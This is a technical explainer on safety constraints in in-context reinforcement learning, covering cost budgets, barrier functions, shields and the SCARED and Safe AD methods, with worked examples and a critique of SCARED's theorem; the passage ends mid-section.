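# Safety feedback and barrier conditions in in-context reinforcement learning: can a frozen policy avoid unsafe actions in new tasks?

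## What a frozen policy can learn, and what counts as safe

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. A policy gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state. Many tasks run in episodes of at most $T$ steps, after which the environment resets. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, and learning means finding a policy with a high expected return.

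In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. It chooses an action with a forward pass, and learning normally also requires a backward pass to update the network's weights. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) uses no backward pass after training. Engineers train a network on many tasks, freeze its weights, and place it in a new task. The policy is then $\pi_\theta(a \mid S_t, H_t)$, where the weights $\theta$ stay constant and the context $H_t$ grows with every step. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) defines an agent as doing ICRL if it adapts through the context and never through gradient updates. This definition includes both recurrent networks that carry the information in their hidden state and transformers that read a long transcript.

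The context normally includes earlier episodes of the same task, which help the policy work out what the task is. For example, in Dark Room, a test task from *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the agent moves on a 9 by 9 grid and must find a goal cell. It sees only its own coordinates, and it returns to the centre after each 20-step episode. The coordinates look the same whatever the goal, so a policy can't tell tasks apart from the current state alone. If it also reads the last four episodes, it can see which cells gave no reward and which cell gave a reward of 1. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting rise in performance with a longer context "in-context improvement".

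### Two ways to pretrain

The first route is imitation. In algorithm distillation, the method of Laskin and colleagues, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm learns each training task from scratch, and the researchers save its whole history, from the clumsy beginning to the competent end. A transformer then learns to predict each action from everything that came before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

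where $n$ runs over tasks, $h$ is the history and $o$ the current observation. Because the source algorithm gets better as its history goes on, a network that predicts the next action well must produce a policy slightly better than the one it has just read. The window has to be long enough to contain some of that improvement, and the data have to show it. The same team trained a comparison network on expert trajectories only and tested it on a ten-armed bandit, a task without states in which each action, or arm, pays a random reward. It did poorly both on familiar tasks and on tasks where the better arms had switched from odd to even numbers.

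The second route maximises reward directly. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm across many tasks and let its activations persist from one episode to the next within a task. The weights learn slowly over all the tasks, while the activations adapt quickly within each one. The objective is total reward over several episodes, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent therefore gains by exploring a new task as quickly as it can, because early discoveries increase its reward in every later episode. If the objective counts only reward, this incentive can make walking into a hazard to see what lies behind it the best move.

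Both routes have limits outside the training tasks. Moeini and colleagues report in their survey that early networks trained to maximise reward did well only on tasks much like those they were trained on. One hypothesis is that such a network identifies which training task the new one resembles and acts as if it were in that task. If so, the policy would avoid what was dangerous in the training task, even where the dangers in the new task are different.

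### What a forward pass can compute

How can a network with constant weights learn at all? The leading hypothesis is that its forward pass carries out a learning algorithm on the context, and by 2026 there are explicit constructions for several algorithms. The simplest case is temporal-difference learning, which nudges the estimated value of a state towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) gives a version for transformers with the usual softmax attention. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, went from estimating values to improving a policy. They wrote down weights with which a single block of linear attention computes exactly one batch update of SARSA, a classical method that learns the value of each action under the policy in use:

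$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[r_{i+1} + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^\top\phi(s_{i+1},a_{i+1}) - \mathbf{w}^\top\phi(s_i,a_i)\big]\,\phi(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $\phi$ is a feature vector for a state and action, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the current value estimates, $\alpha$ is a step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They also proved that training converges to such weights if it starts close enough to them.

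Q-learning is harder, because it must compare all the actions available in the next state and can learn from data that a worse policy collected. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) implements it with two layers. The first takes a weighted average over the next actions, with a temperature $\tau$ that sets how strongly the average favours the best one, and the second makes the update. As $\tau$ falls to zero, the result becomes ordinary Q-learning. But in the paper's random-task model, the worst-case number of training steps near the solution grows as $\tau^{-5}$, so halving the temperature multiplies that number by 32. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives the broadest result. For any sufficiently smooth learning rule with finitely many actions and a horizon of $H$ steps, some frozen transformer matches the rule's action probabilities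 to within $\epsilon$ at every possible history. Its expected return then differs from the rule's by at most $BH\epsilon$, where $B$ is the largest possible return.

These theorems concern what attention can compute. In the SARSA and Q-learning constructions, the prompt already contains the current estimates $\mathbf{w}$, and the network is trained to return new ones that match the textbook update. A network trained by algorithm distillation is given neither the estimates nor that training target, so what it computes is a separate, empirical question. If a cost replaces the reward $r$, the SARSA formula estimates future cost, so a frozen network can in principle learn from harm as well as from success.

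A second theory describes the behaviour from outside. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive that a network which minimises the distillation loss perfectly would satisfy

$$\pi(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\,P(a_t \mid x_t, M).$$

It would infer from its history $x_t$ how probable each task $M$ is, and act as the source algorithm would in a task drawn from those probabilities. This is posterior sampling, and it would be useful for safety because the agent's caution would follow its actual uncertainty. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on bandits, using the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action from a context, and two variants that also predict rewards, one of them trained much as in algorithm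 distillation. A posterior sampler would ignore the order of past pulls and any change to individual rewards that leaves each arm's count and total the same. The trained networks failed every test of these properties, including networks whose results closely matched those of Thompson sampling, the standard posterior sampler for bandits. Each test sampled 5,000 environments, enough to detect even a slight deviation, so the tiny p-values are little guide to how large the deviations are. The tests also covered only bandits, which have no states. Still, they show that good performance is poor evidence that a network weighs its uncertainty correctly.

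### Costs, budgets and the constrained problem

Unlike an ordinary trained agent, which learns before deployment, an ICRL agent explores during deployment. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that the agent must be safe while it adapts, not only afterwards. They use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost function $c$ and a user-chosen budget $\delta$ to the ordinary process. After each action the agent receives a cost $C_{t+1} = c(S_t, A_t)$ along with the reward, and both go into the context. The total cost of an episode $\tau$ is $G_c(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t$. The agent must maximise expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below $\delta$.

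Keeping cost separate from reward lets the user set a budget for tolerable harm directly and change it later. If the two were merged into one number, the designer would have to decide in advance how much reward to subtract for each collision.

The cost-to-go at step $t$ is the cost still to come, $\sum_{i=t+1}^{T} C_i$, which is unknown until the episode ends. The remaining budget is the cost the agent may still incur, $B_t = \delta - \sum_{i=1}^{t} C_i$. With a budget $\delta$ of 5 and costs of 1, 0 and 2 so far, the remaining budget is 2. The two are easy to confuse because some policies take a "cost-to-go" as an input. SCARED, the pretraining method of Moeini and colleagues, sets that input to $\delta$ at the start of each episode and subtracts each cost as it arrives, so the input is actually the remaining budget.

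### Four meanings of "safe"

Suppose a step has a cost of 1 if it enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and an agent has a cost budget of 3 per episode. Its first five episodes have costs of 9, 3, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 14 and an average of 2.8. Assume also that every repetition of the deployment gives the same numbers, so expected and observed costs are equal.

| Requirement | Condition | Costs 9, 3, 1, 1, 0 with $\delta = 3$ |
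|---|---|---|
| Average cost over $K$ episodes | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta$ | Met: 2.8 |
| Expected cost in each episode | $\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta$ for every $k$ | Failed: 9 in the first episode |
| High-probability limit | $P(G_c(\tau_k) \le \delta) \ge 1 - \epsilon$ for every $k$ | Failed: the first episode never stays within 3 |
| State-wise safety | No unsafe state at any step | Failed: 14 unsafe steps |

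The main methods of safe ICRL differ in which of the top two rows they target. SCARED targets the expected cost of each episode. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) states its goal as an average over the test episodes, which allows low-cost later episodes to offset a high-cost first one. This offsetting is impossible if a robot breaks in its first episode and cannot run any more.

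An expected-cost limit also allows rare disasters. If an episode has a cost of 0 nine times in ten and 20 the tenth time, its expected cost is 2. That is within a budget of 3 on average, but one run in ten exceeds the budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its guarantee limits expected cost and does not ensure that every realised trajectory stays within budget. The high-probability clause in its theorem refers to the chance that the expected-cost limit holds for all the policies chosen during learning. Readers of this literature therefore need to check what "with probability 95 percent" refers to.

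Meeting a high-probability limit does not guarantee that the expected cost stays within budget. Suppose an episode has cost 0 with probability 0.96 and cost 100 with probability 0.04. It meets a 95 percent limit with a budget of 3, but its expected cost is 4. The strictest form sets $\epsilon$ to zero, so the cost must stay within budget with probability 1, which implies the expected-cost limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as the "almost surely" version.

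*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes state-wise safety as a hard cost constraint at every step, with no tolerable total. *FISAR* (2020) still expresses this as a budget by requiring that the number of violations not exceed zero. Because a count cannot be negative, an expected count of zero means that the count is zero with probability one. The average, per-episode and state-wise requirements are therefore equivalent at a zero budget, but they differ as soon as the user allows any harm.

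A small positive allowance still limits the chance of entering an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty slightly below 1 for each unsafe state and subtracts a small amount for each safe one. It sets these amounts so that, without discounting, the constraint holds only if the expected number of unsafe states is at most a small number such as 0.05. The chance of entering at least one unsafe state cannot exceed that expected number, so it is at most 5 percent. However, a policy can keep this chance below 5 percent and still break the constraint. For example, if it fails in 4 percent of runs and then spends ten steps in unsafe states, the expected number is 0.4.

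### Barrier functions and shields

Control theory approaches state-wise safety from the other end and asks which actions keep the system where safety can still be maintained. Let $h$ be a function of the state $x$ and let the safe set be all states with $h(x) \ge 0$. In discrete time, $h$ is a barrier function if from every safe state some available action leads to a next state with

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

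A controller that always picks such an action keeps the system in the set. If $h(x_0) \ge 0$, applying the inequality repeatedly gives $h(x_t) \ge (1-\eta)^t h(x_0) \ge 0$ at every later step. Control theorists call this property forward invariance. The constant $\eta$ limits how fast the system may use up its margin. For example, if a trolley that can stop instantly is 8 metres from a drop, $h$ is its distance from the edge, and $\eta = 0.25$, then the trolley must stay at least 6 metres away after one step and 4.5 metres after two, and it never reaches the edge.

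Distance alone would be a bad choice of $h$ for anything with momentum. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so no action can prevent a crash, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. A proper barrier subtracts the stopping distance from the distance to the wall, which gives −15, so the car is already outside the safe set.

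The condition refers to the next state, so a controller that checks it before acting needs a model of the dynamics to predict that state. If the floor is slippery and the trolley travels further than the model predicts, the predicted state can satisfy the inequality while the actual state violates it. With $\eta = 0.25$, the trolley would have to travel more than four times as far as predicted to go over the edge. With $\eta = 1$, the check would approve a move right up to the edge, and any slip would then send the trolley over. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, observe that guarantees of this kind typically assume perfect knowledge of the dynamics, and that methods which tolerate model error usually need a backup controller already known to be safe. Their method learns the dynamics during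 operation and needs neither, but it must be given the barrier function and bounds on how fast the system can change and how complicated the unknown part can be. It must also sample often enough.

A shield is a rule that applies such a check at run time. It sits between the policy and the environment and removes or downweights actions that fail. The standard design in control, the safety filter, replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition. A soft shield only makes risky actions less likely, so it can still let one through. The Q-Barrier of Kwon and colleagues is mainly a soft shield. Because it checks actions using a learned prediction of future cost, they treat its barrier as a risk signal rather than a certificate.

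### The first episode

An agent starts a new task with an empty context. Chen and colleagues note that its action probabilities at that point can be read as the network's prior, since they contain no information about the new environment. How much harm can the agent do before its context becomes useful?

Moeini and colleagues test SCARED on a hazardous version of Dark Room, a 9 by 9 grid with, for example, 25 hidden obstacles. The agent starts at the centre, senses only its position, and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. The obstacles cluster near the centre in training and near the edge in testing, but a uniform layout is easier to analyse. If the starting cell is clear and the 25 obstacles lie at random among the other 80 cells, each unvisited cell has a 25/80, or about 31 percent, chance of being hazardous. Eight steps onto new cells then incur a total cost of 2.5 on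 average, and the chance of avoiding every obstacle is about 4 percent. Even with a cost budget of 3, which is above the average, the agent would exceed the budget in about one run in five.

Reading the context more cleverly does not change the 2.5 figure. If the agent has found three hazards in its first eight cells, 22 remain among the other 72, so the next new cell has a 30.6 percent chance of being dangerous. If it has found none, the chance is 34.7 percent. Under a uniform layout, the agent can learn almost nothing from its record about cells it has not entered. The record becomes useful on the second visit, when the agent can safely retrace the clear cells and avoid the hazards it knows.

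Even a perfect learner cannot always avoid a hazard it has no information about. Consider a fork with two unvisited cells, exactly one of them hazardous, each with probability one half. The two possible tasks produce identical contexts up to the fork, so a frozen policy must choose the left cell with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected cost is $\frac{1}{2}p + \frac{1}{2}(1-p) = \frac{1}{2}$, whatever $p$ is. The policy cannot use costs in the context to identify a hazard until the agent has had some relevant experience. The agent need not hit that particular hazard to get this experience. Where hazards cluster, hitting one provides evidence about the neighbouring cells, but a policy can use the clustering only if it learned about it in training.

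Early safety therefore has to come from something other than the context. Prior training can provide it if the dangers in the new task are roughly where they were in the old ones. A budget can allow the first mistakes, but this gives up state-wise safety. The agent can also have an action known to be safe, such as staying put in the original Dark Room. On the uniform grid with a budget of zero, that is the only action the agent can justify. An agent that never leaves the centre incurs no costs, but it also doesn't find the goal or add anything to its context that would help it do better in the next episode.

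## Training a policy to respond to costs in its history: the method and its theorem

A frozen policy has past costs in its context, but it responds to them appropriately only if its training linked costs to actions. Researchers first worked on an easier problem, in which the policy acts in one known task and the user sets a cost limit at run time. This work was in offline reinforcement learning, where a network learns from logged trajectories without acting in the environment.

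### A cost limit as an input

The Decision Transformer is a network that predicts each logged action from recent states and actions and from a label called the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come in that trajectory. At run time nobody knows the future rewards, so the user enters a desired return instead. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added the cost-to-go as a further label. With labels of 80 and 10, the user asks for a return of 80 at a cost of at most 10. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost that have just arrived:

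$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t.$$

The same rule still appears in *CORMA* (2026), which deals with several constraints at once.

The return and cost targets can conflict. Suppose the best logged trajectory with a cost of at most 10 has a return of 60 and a cost of 8. If the network is asked for a return of 80 and a cost of 10, no logged behaviour satisfies both targets, and it might exceed the cost limit to reach the return. Liu and colleagues therefore generate many impossible requests and pair each one with the best safe trajectory. Here they would copy the trajectory, add 20 to all its return labels and 2 to all its cost labels, and put the copy in the training data. The network then learns to accept a lower return when it can't meet both targets.

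Liu and colleagues tested five simulated-robot tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. Their full method had an average cost of 0.72. Without the relabelled trajectories, the average rose to 1.54, above the limit. A Decision Transformer with only the cost label added averaged 4.42.

In the logs, a cost label is the cost that the trajectory went on to incur. A network trained on these labels and given a limit of 10 therefore imitates trajectories with a cost of about 10, and it learns little about how to act under that limit from a trajectory with a cost of 2. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) object in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this treats a limit like a target. Exceeding a cost limit makes a policy unacceptable, while missing a return target only makes it less useful. Logs may also contain few trajectories close to the limit, where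 a small error is enough to exceed it.

Their remedy is to fix a limit $\kappa$, discard every trajectory whose total cost $C(\tau)$ is above it, and shift the cost labels of the rest:

$$\hat C'_t = \hat C_t + \big(\kappa - C(\tau)\big).$$

For example, with a limit of $\kappa = 10$, a trajectory with costs of 0, 1, 2 and 1 has original labels of 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, and shifted labels of 10, 10, 9, 7 and 6. Each original label equals the total cost minus the costs so far, so each shifted label equals $\kappa$ minus the costs so far, which is the remaining budget. The input therefore means the same thing in training as at run time, and every safe trajectory becomes an example of acceptable behaviour under the limit. The drawback is that a new limit requires new training, because both the filter and the shift depend on $\kappa$.

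Su and colleagues' method kept the average cost within the limit on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks. In the three tasks where it failed, the high-reward trajectories in the logs also had high costs. The averages are taken over three different limits, so we can infer little from them about single episodes.

Su and colleagues also offer a safety theorem, but its assumption, as printed, is too weak for its conclusion. Suppose the policy implicitly predicts its own costs with an average error of at most $\sigma$ per step over $H$ steps, and let $m$ be a safety margin larger than $\sigma H$. According to the theorem, the expected total cost is then at most $\kappa - (m - \sigma H)$. But the theorem assumes only that the predicted total is at most $\kappa - m/2$. If $\kappa = 10$, $H = 30$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $m = 4$, a policy could predict a total of 8 and incur 11, which exceeds the theorem's bound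 of 9. Requiring a predicted total of at most $\kappa - m$ would repair the bound on expected cost. The repaired theorem would still depend on accurate predictions, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that these can fail in states far from the logged data.

### Safe algorithm distillation

Both of these methods use a short window of recent steps from a familiar task and cannot discover, over several episodes, where the hazards of a new task lie. Moeini and colleagues made this possible by adding return and cost labels to algorithm distillation, a method they call safe algorithm distillation (Safe AD). For each training task, they run PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises that multiple while the cost is above a limit. They then distil its learning histories in the usual way, except that the transformer also receives the return-to-go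 and the cost-to-go when it predicts each action.

The policy can work out the task from the rewards and costs in its context, while the labels specify the trade-off between reward and cost that the user wants. The return label also indicates how far the logged learner had progressed, which may not be clear from a short context. In the hazardous Dark Room, the network reads 100 steps at a time, a little over three full episodes, from learning histories of 50,000 steps each.

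Safe AD can learn only the behaviour in its logs, so they must be large enough to cover many combinations of task, stage of learning, return and cost. In Dark Room, Moeini and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian cost limits of 0, 2.5 and 5 for variety. For the simulated robots, they set a single limit of 0 and relied on the learner's early mistakes to supply high-cost episodes. They collected 2 to 5 million steps for the robots, compared with the 1 to 2 million usual in offline work. When they cut the Dark Room data to 5 percent, the policy behaved randomly on the test layouts. They also tried training on data that was easier to collect, from a single optimal policy with random noise added to its actions. This failed on the test layouts too, because the data contained random errors but no examples of a learner locating obstacles and then avoiding them.

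A large set of such logs is not necessarily informative about budgets. An improving learner usually has its high-cost episodes early, while it is still clumsy. A larger budget may therefore prompt the network to act clumsily when the user wants it to explore boldly. This would fit Moeini and colleagues' finding that Safe AD's return in Dark Room tended to fall as the budget grew.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the PPO-Lagrangian learner with a hand-designed teacher whose caution depends on the remaining budget. The teacher sees only what the student will see, so it too must search for the goal. In Dark Room, it tries a new move with probability

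$$0.1 + 0.9\,\min(B/B_{\max},\, 1),$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max}$ is 15. Otherwise it waits, though never more than twice in a row. With the full 15 left it always tries something new, and with 3 left it does so 28 percent of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest path it knows to be free of costs. The cost label in these logs is the remaining budget, as in the shifted labels of Su and colleagues.

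The team drew a new starting budget for each history. To measure how much variety this added, they divided the possible pairs of return label and remaining budget into 400 cells. In Dark Room, logs with one fixed starting budget covered 179 cells, and those with varied budgets covered all 400. In the two navigation tasks, both kinds of log covered the same 40 cells, although the varied budgets spread the steps more evenly among them. Better coverage makes it more likely that the student was trained on a request like the user's. However, a person must still write a search rule, an expert and a switching rule for every kind of environment.

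### One constraint for every episode

SCARED, the main proposal of Moeini and colleagues, has no teacher. It follows the reward-maximising route, so the network has to discover for itself how to explore within a budget. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total return over $K$ episodes of one task. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k.$$

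The sum rewards early exploration, but each episode has its own constraint, so a policy can't offset high costs in the first episode with lower costs later.

The textbook way to handle constraints is to turn them into prices. Write $g_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta$ for the excess of episode $k$ over its budget, and give each episode a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$. The constrained problem then becomes

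$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; \Big[\, J(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, g_k(\pi) \Big].$$

The policy maximises return minus a penalty, which is the episode's excess cost over its budget multiplied by a weight. Each episode has its own penalty weight, which training raises while the episode is over budget and lowers when it is under.

Using a separate multiplier for each episode works badly here. The designer would have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and whenever a training run contained fewer, the later multipliers would miss an update and lag behind the others, making training unstable. There is also no reason for the multipliers to differ in kind, since they all belong to the same cost function.

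Sharing one multiplier solves these problems but introduces a new one. If training replaced every $\lambda_k$ with the same $\lambda$, the penalty would be $\lambda \sum_k g_k$, and episodes under budget would offset episodes over budget. With a budget of 3 and expected costs of 7, 1 and 1, the excesses $g_k$ are 4, −2 and −2. They sum to zero, so the penalty would be zero for any $\lambda$, even though the first episode is over budget. The penalty would constrain only the average cost across episodes, rather than the cost of each one. It would also push a policy to keep reducing costs in episodes that are already safe.

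SCARED avoids this with a hinge, $[x]_+ = \max\{x, 0\}$, which ignores any episode within its budget:

$$L_\Sigma(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} [g_k(\pi)]_+ .$$

Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier, and the update depends only on the worst episode:

$$\pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_\pi L_\Sigma(\pi, \lambda_t), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \big[\lambda_t + \eta \max_k g_k(\pi_{t+1})\big]_+ ,$$

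where $t$ now counts training updates and $\eta$ is a step size.

Take a budget of 3, a current multiplier of 0.5, a step size of 0.1, and a policy with the following expected costs.

| Episode | Expected cost | Excess $g_k$ | Hinge $[g_k]_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The hinges sum to 5, so the penalty is $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$. The worst excess is 4, so the multiplier rises to $0.5 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.9$. The same behaviour would now incur a penalty of 4.5. If the policy then improves and its costs fall to 2.5, 2 and 1, the penalty is zero. The worst excess is now −0.5, so the multiplier drops to 0.85.

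### The training loop

The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input. Unlike Safe AD, SCARED has no return target, so the user can't request a return that conflicts with the budget. The policy is trained to maximize return within the budget. Each training history starts with a different budget, drawn from between 1 and 15 in Dark Room and between 10 and 50 in the robot navigation tasks, so the network trains on both tight and generous limits.

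The learning algorithm is an actor-critic method. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and separate networks, the critics, estimate their consequences. A round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a training task and a starting budget. Run the current policy for $K$ episodes, subtracting each cost from the remaining budget and restoring the starting value when a new episode begins. The context continues to grow across episodes.
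2. Store the full history and draw a batch of stored histories.
3. Train a reward critic $Q$ and a cost critic $Q^c$. Each learns to match the number that has just arrived plus its own discounted estimate for the next step.
4. Update the actor and the multiplier.

In Dark Room, a history has 50 episodes of at most 30 steps, and in the robot tasks it has 20 episodes of at most 75 steps. Both add up to at most 1,500 steps, the length of the transformer's window, so the policy can use everything that has happened since the task began.

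The actor minimises

$$-Q(s_t, \hat a_t) + \lambda\, v_e\, Q^c(s_t, \hat a_t),$$

where $\hat a_t$ is an action drawn from the current policy and $v_e$ is 1 if the stored episode went over budget and 0 otherwise. This switch plays the part of the hinge, though the two are not quite equivalent. The hinge in $L_\Sigma$ applies to an episode's expected cost, while the switch reacts to the cost that one run actually incurred. Take again the episode that costs 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. With a budget of 3 the formula imposes no penalty, but the loop penalises the policy whenever the expensive case occurs. The multiplier is affected in the same way, because the average of the worst observed cost in a history is at least as high as the worst expected cost. In this respect, the training loop is stricter than the problem it is meant to solve.

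The printed pseudocode for SCARED appears to contain two errors. It resets the running maximum at the start of every episode, so the multiplier update would use the cost of the last episode instead of the worst one. With the costs of 7, 4 and 1 above, the multiplier would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 instead of rising to 0.9. The pseudocode also compares each episode's cost with a fixed budget $\delta$, even though the starting budget varies between histories. If $\delta$ were 5, a policy with an allowance of 15 would be penalized for incurring a cost of 10. These are probably errors of presentation, because the formulas and the surrounding explanation use the worst episode and a policy that responds to its allowance.

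### Theorem 1 and its proof

The hinge and the shared multiplier change the original problem, and Moeini and colleagues prove a theorem about whether these changes preserve its solution. They call a pair $(\bar\pi, \bar\lambda)$ a fixed point if $\bar\pi$ maximises $L_\Sigma(\cdot, \bar\lambda)$ and the multiplier update leaves $\bar\lambda$ unchanged for every sufficiently small step size.

The theorem assumes that expected returns and costs are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, and that some policy is optimal among those that satisfy all the constraints. It also assumes that the original problem has zero duality gap, meaning that the min-max problem with separate multipliers has the same value as the constrained problem, and that some set of multipliers $\lambda^\star$ attains it.

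Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that every fixed point satisfies all the constraints and has the highest return of any policy that does. It also states that every optimal policy $\pi^\star$ forms a fixed point with any multiplier $\bar\lambda \ge \|\lambda^\star\|_\infty$, where $\|\lambda^\star\|_\infty$ is the largest of the optimal separate multipliers.

The proof that a fixed point is optimal starts from the fact that the multiplier stays constant there. This requires the worst excess to be exactly zero if the multiplier is positive, and zero or negative if the multiplier is zero. Either way, no episode exceeds its budget, so the hinge penalty of $\bar\pi$ is zero. An optimal policy $\pi^\star$ also has no penalty. Since $\bar\pi$ maximises return minus penalty over all policies, its return is at least that of $\pi^\star$, and it can't be higher because $\bar\pi$ satisfies the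 same constraints. This half of the theorem does not use the zero duality gap.

The converse does use it. For any policy $\pi$ and any $\bar\lambda \ge \|\lambda^\star\|_\infty$,

$$J(\pi) - \bar\lambda \sum_k [g_k(\pi)]_+ \;\le\; J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda^\star_k\, g_k(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^\star).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $\bar\lambda$ is at least as large as each $\lambda^\star_k$ and a hinge is never smaller than the excess inside it. The right-hand inequality follows from the zero duality gap. The policy $\pi^\star$ has no penalty, so it reaches the upper bound $J(\pi^\star)$ and maximises $L_\Sigma$. It remains to show that the multiplier stays constant. At an optimum, an episode can have a positive optimal multiplier only if it uses its whole budget. So if $\|\lambda^\star\|_\infty$ is positive, the worst excess is zero and the update leaves the multiplier unchanged.

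Suppose, for example, that a task has one episode and a budget of 3. The agent can stay put, with a return and cost of 0, or take a shortcut, with a return of 10 and a cost of 6. The best policy within the budget chooses each option with probability 1/2, for an expected return of 5 and an expected cost of 3. The optimal multiplier is $5/3$. At that value, always taking the shortcut exceeds the budget by 3 but also scores $10 - \frac{5}{3} \times 3 = 5$, so the penalised objective doesn't favour the safe policy over the unsafe one. With any higher multiplier, the safe policy scores strictly better.

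### Where the theorem stops

The claim about every multiplier at or above the threshold is false when no episode uses its whole budget. If the budget in the example is raised to 8, the agent can always take the shortcut, the constraint no longer matters, and $\lambda^\star$ is zero. By the theorem as stated, the shortcut and a multiplier of 0.5 should form a fixed point. But the excess is −2, so with a step size of 0.1 the next multiplier is 0.3, and it keeps falling to zero. The printed proof covers only the case $\bar\lambda = \|\lambda^\star\|_\infty$, where it is correct. In fact, any multiplier at or above the threshold gives a fixed point if at least one episode uses its whole budget, but only zero does if none uses it all. The error is harmless in practice because the shortcut remains the best policy while the multiplier falls.

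The lack of a convergence result is more serious. Moeini and colleagues argue that persistent violations raise the multiplier until the penalty rules them out, but they treat a full convergence proof as out of scope. Their updates also assume that training finds the best policy for the current multiplier before the multiplier changes. In practice, the training loop takes a gradient step on a transformer, using critics that have errors. The theorem therefore identifies good stopping points for training but does not show that training reaches one.

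The zero-gap assumption can fail if the agent can't toss a coin. With a budget of 3, staying put is then the only policy within budget. Its return is 0, but the min-max problem still has a value of 5, and no fixed point exists. At a multiplier of 3.3, the shortcut scores 0.1 and beats staying put, so the multiplier rises to 3.6. At 3.6, the shortcut scores −0.8, which is worse than staying put, so the multiplier falls back to 3.3. Training would alternate forever between an episode that costs 6 and one that costs 0. A policy that samples its actions can represent this coin toss, but a network of limited size may not be able to represent every useful mixture. The assumption is therefore less secure for trained networks than for the set of all possible policies.

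A policy that stays within budget must also exist from the first episode onwards, when the context is empty. An agent that can wait without cost always has such a policy. If every available action carries a risk, a strict budget may be impossible to meet, and the multiplier would then grow without bound.

The theorem applies only to the tasks over which training optimises. Its expectations can include an average over those tasks, in which case a policy could meet a budget of 3 while incurring a cost of 5 in half of them and 1 in the other half. The theorem also contains no term for the difference between training and deployment. Suppose the hazard lies to the left of a fork in every training task, and the budget is zero. A policy that always goes right is optimal and forms a fixed point. In a new task with the hazard on the right, the same policy incurs a cost in its first episode, even though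 every assumption of the theorem still holds for the training tasks. Moeini and colleagues separately prove that the overlap between training and test positions in their shifted layouts vanishes as one set is concentrated at the centre and the other at the edge. This shows that the test can be made very different from training, but the evidence that SCARED stays within budget there comes from experiments.

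### A multiplier that keeps changing after training

SCARED uses its multiplier only during training, to shape the policy's weights. At deployment, the policy chooses actions using only its context and its remaining budget. If an episode exceeds the budget, the policy acts more cautiously in the next one only to the extent that it learned to do so in training.

Kwon and colleagues add an explicit correction to Safe AD, which they call A-Lag. They train a small extra output $\hat c$ to predict the immediate cost of each action, in scaled units, and then reweight the frozen policy's choices:

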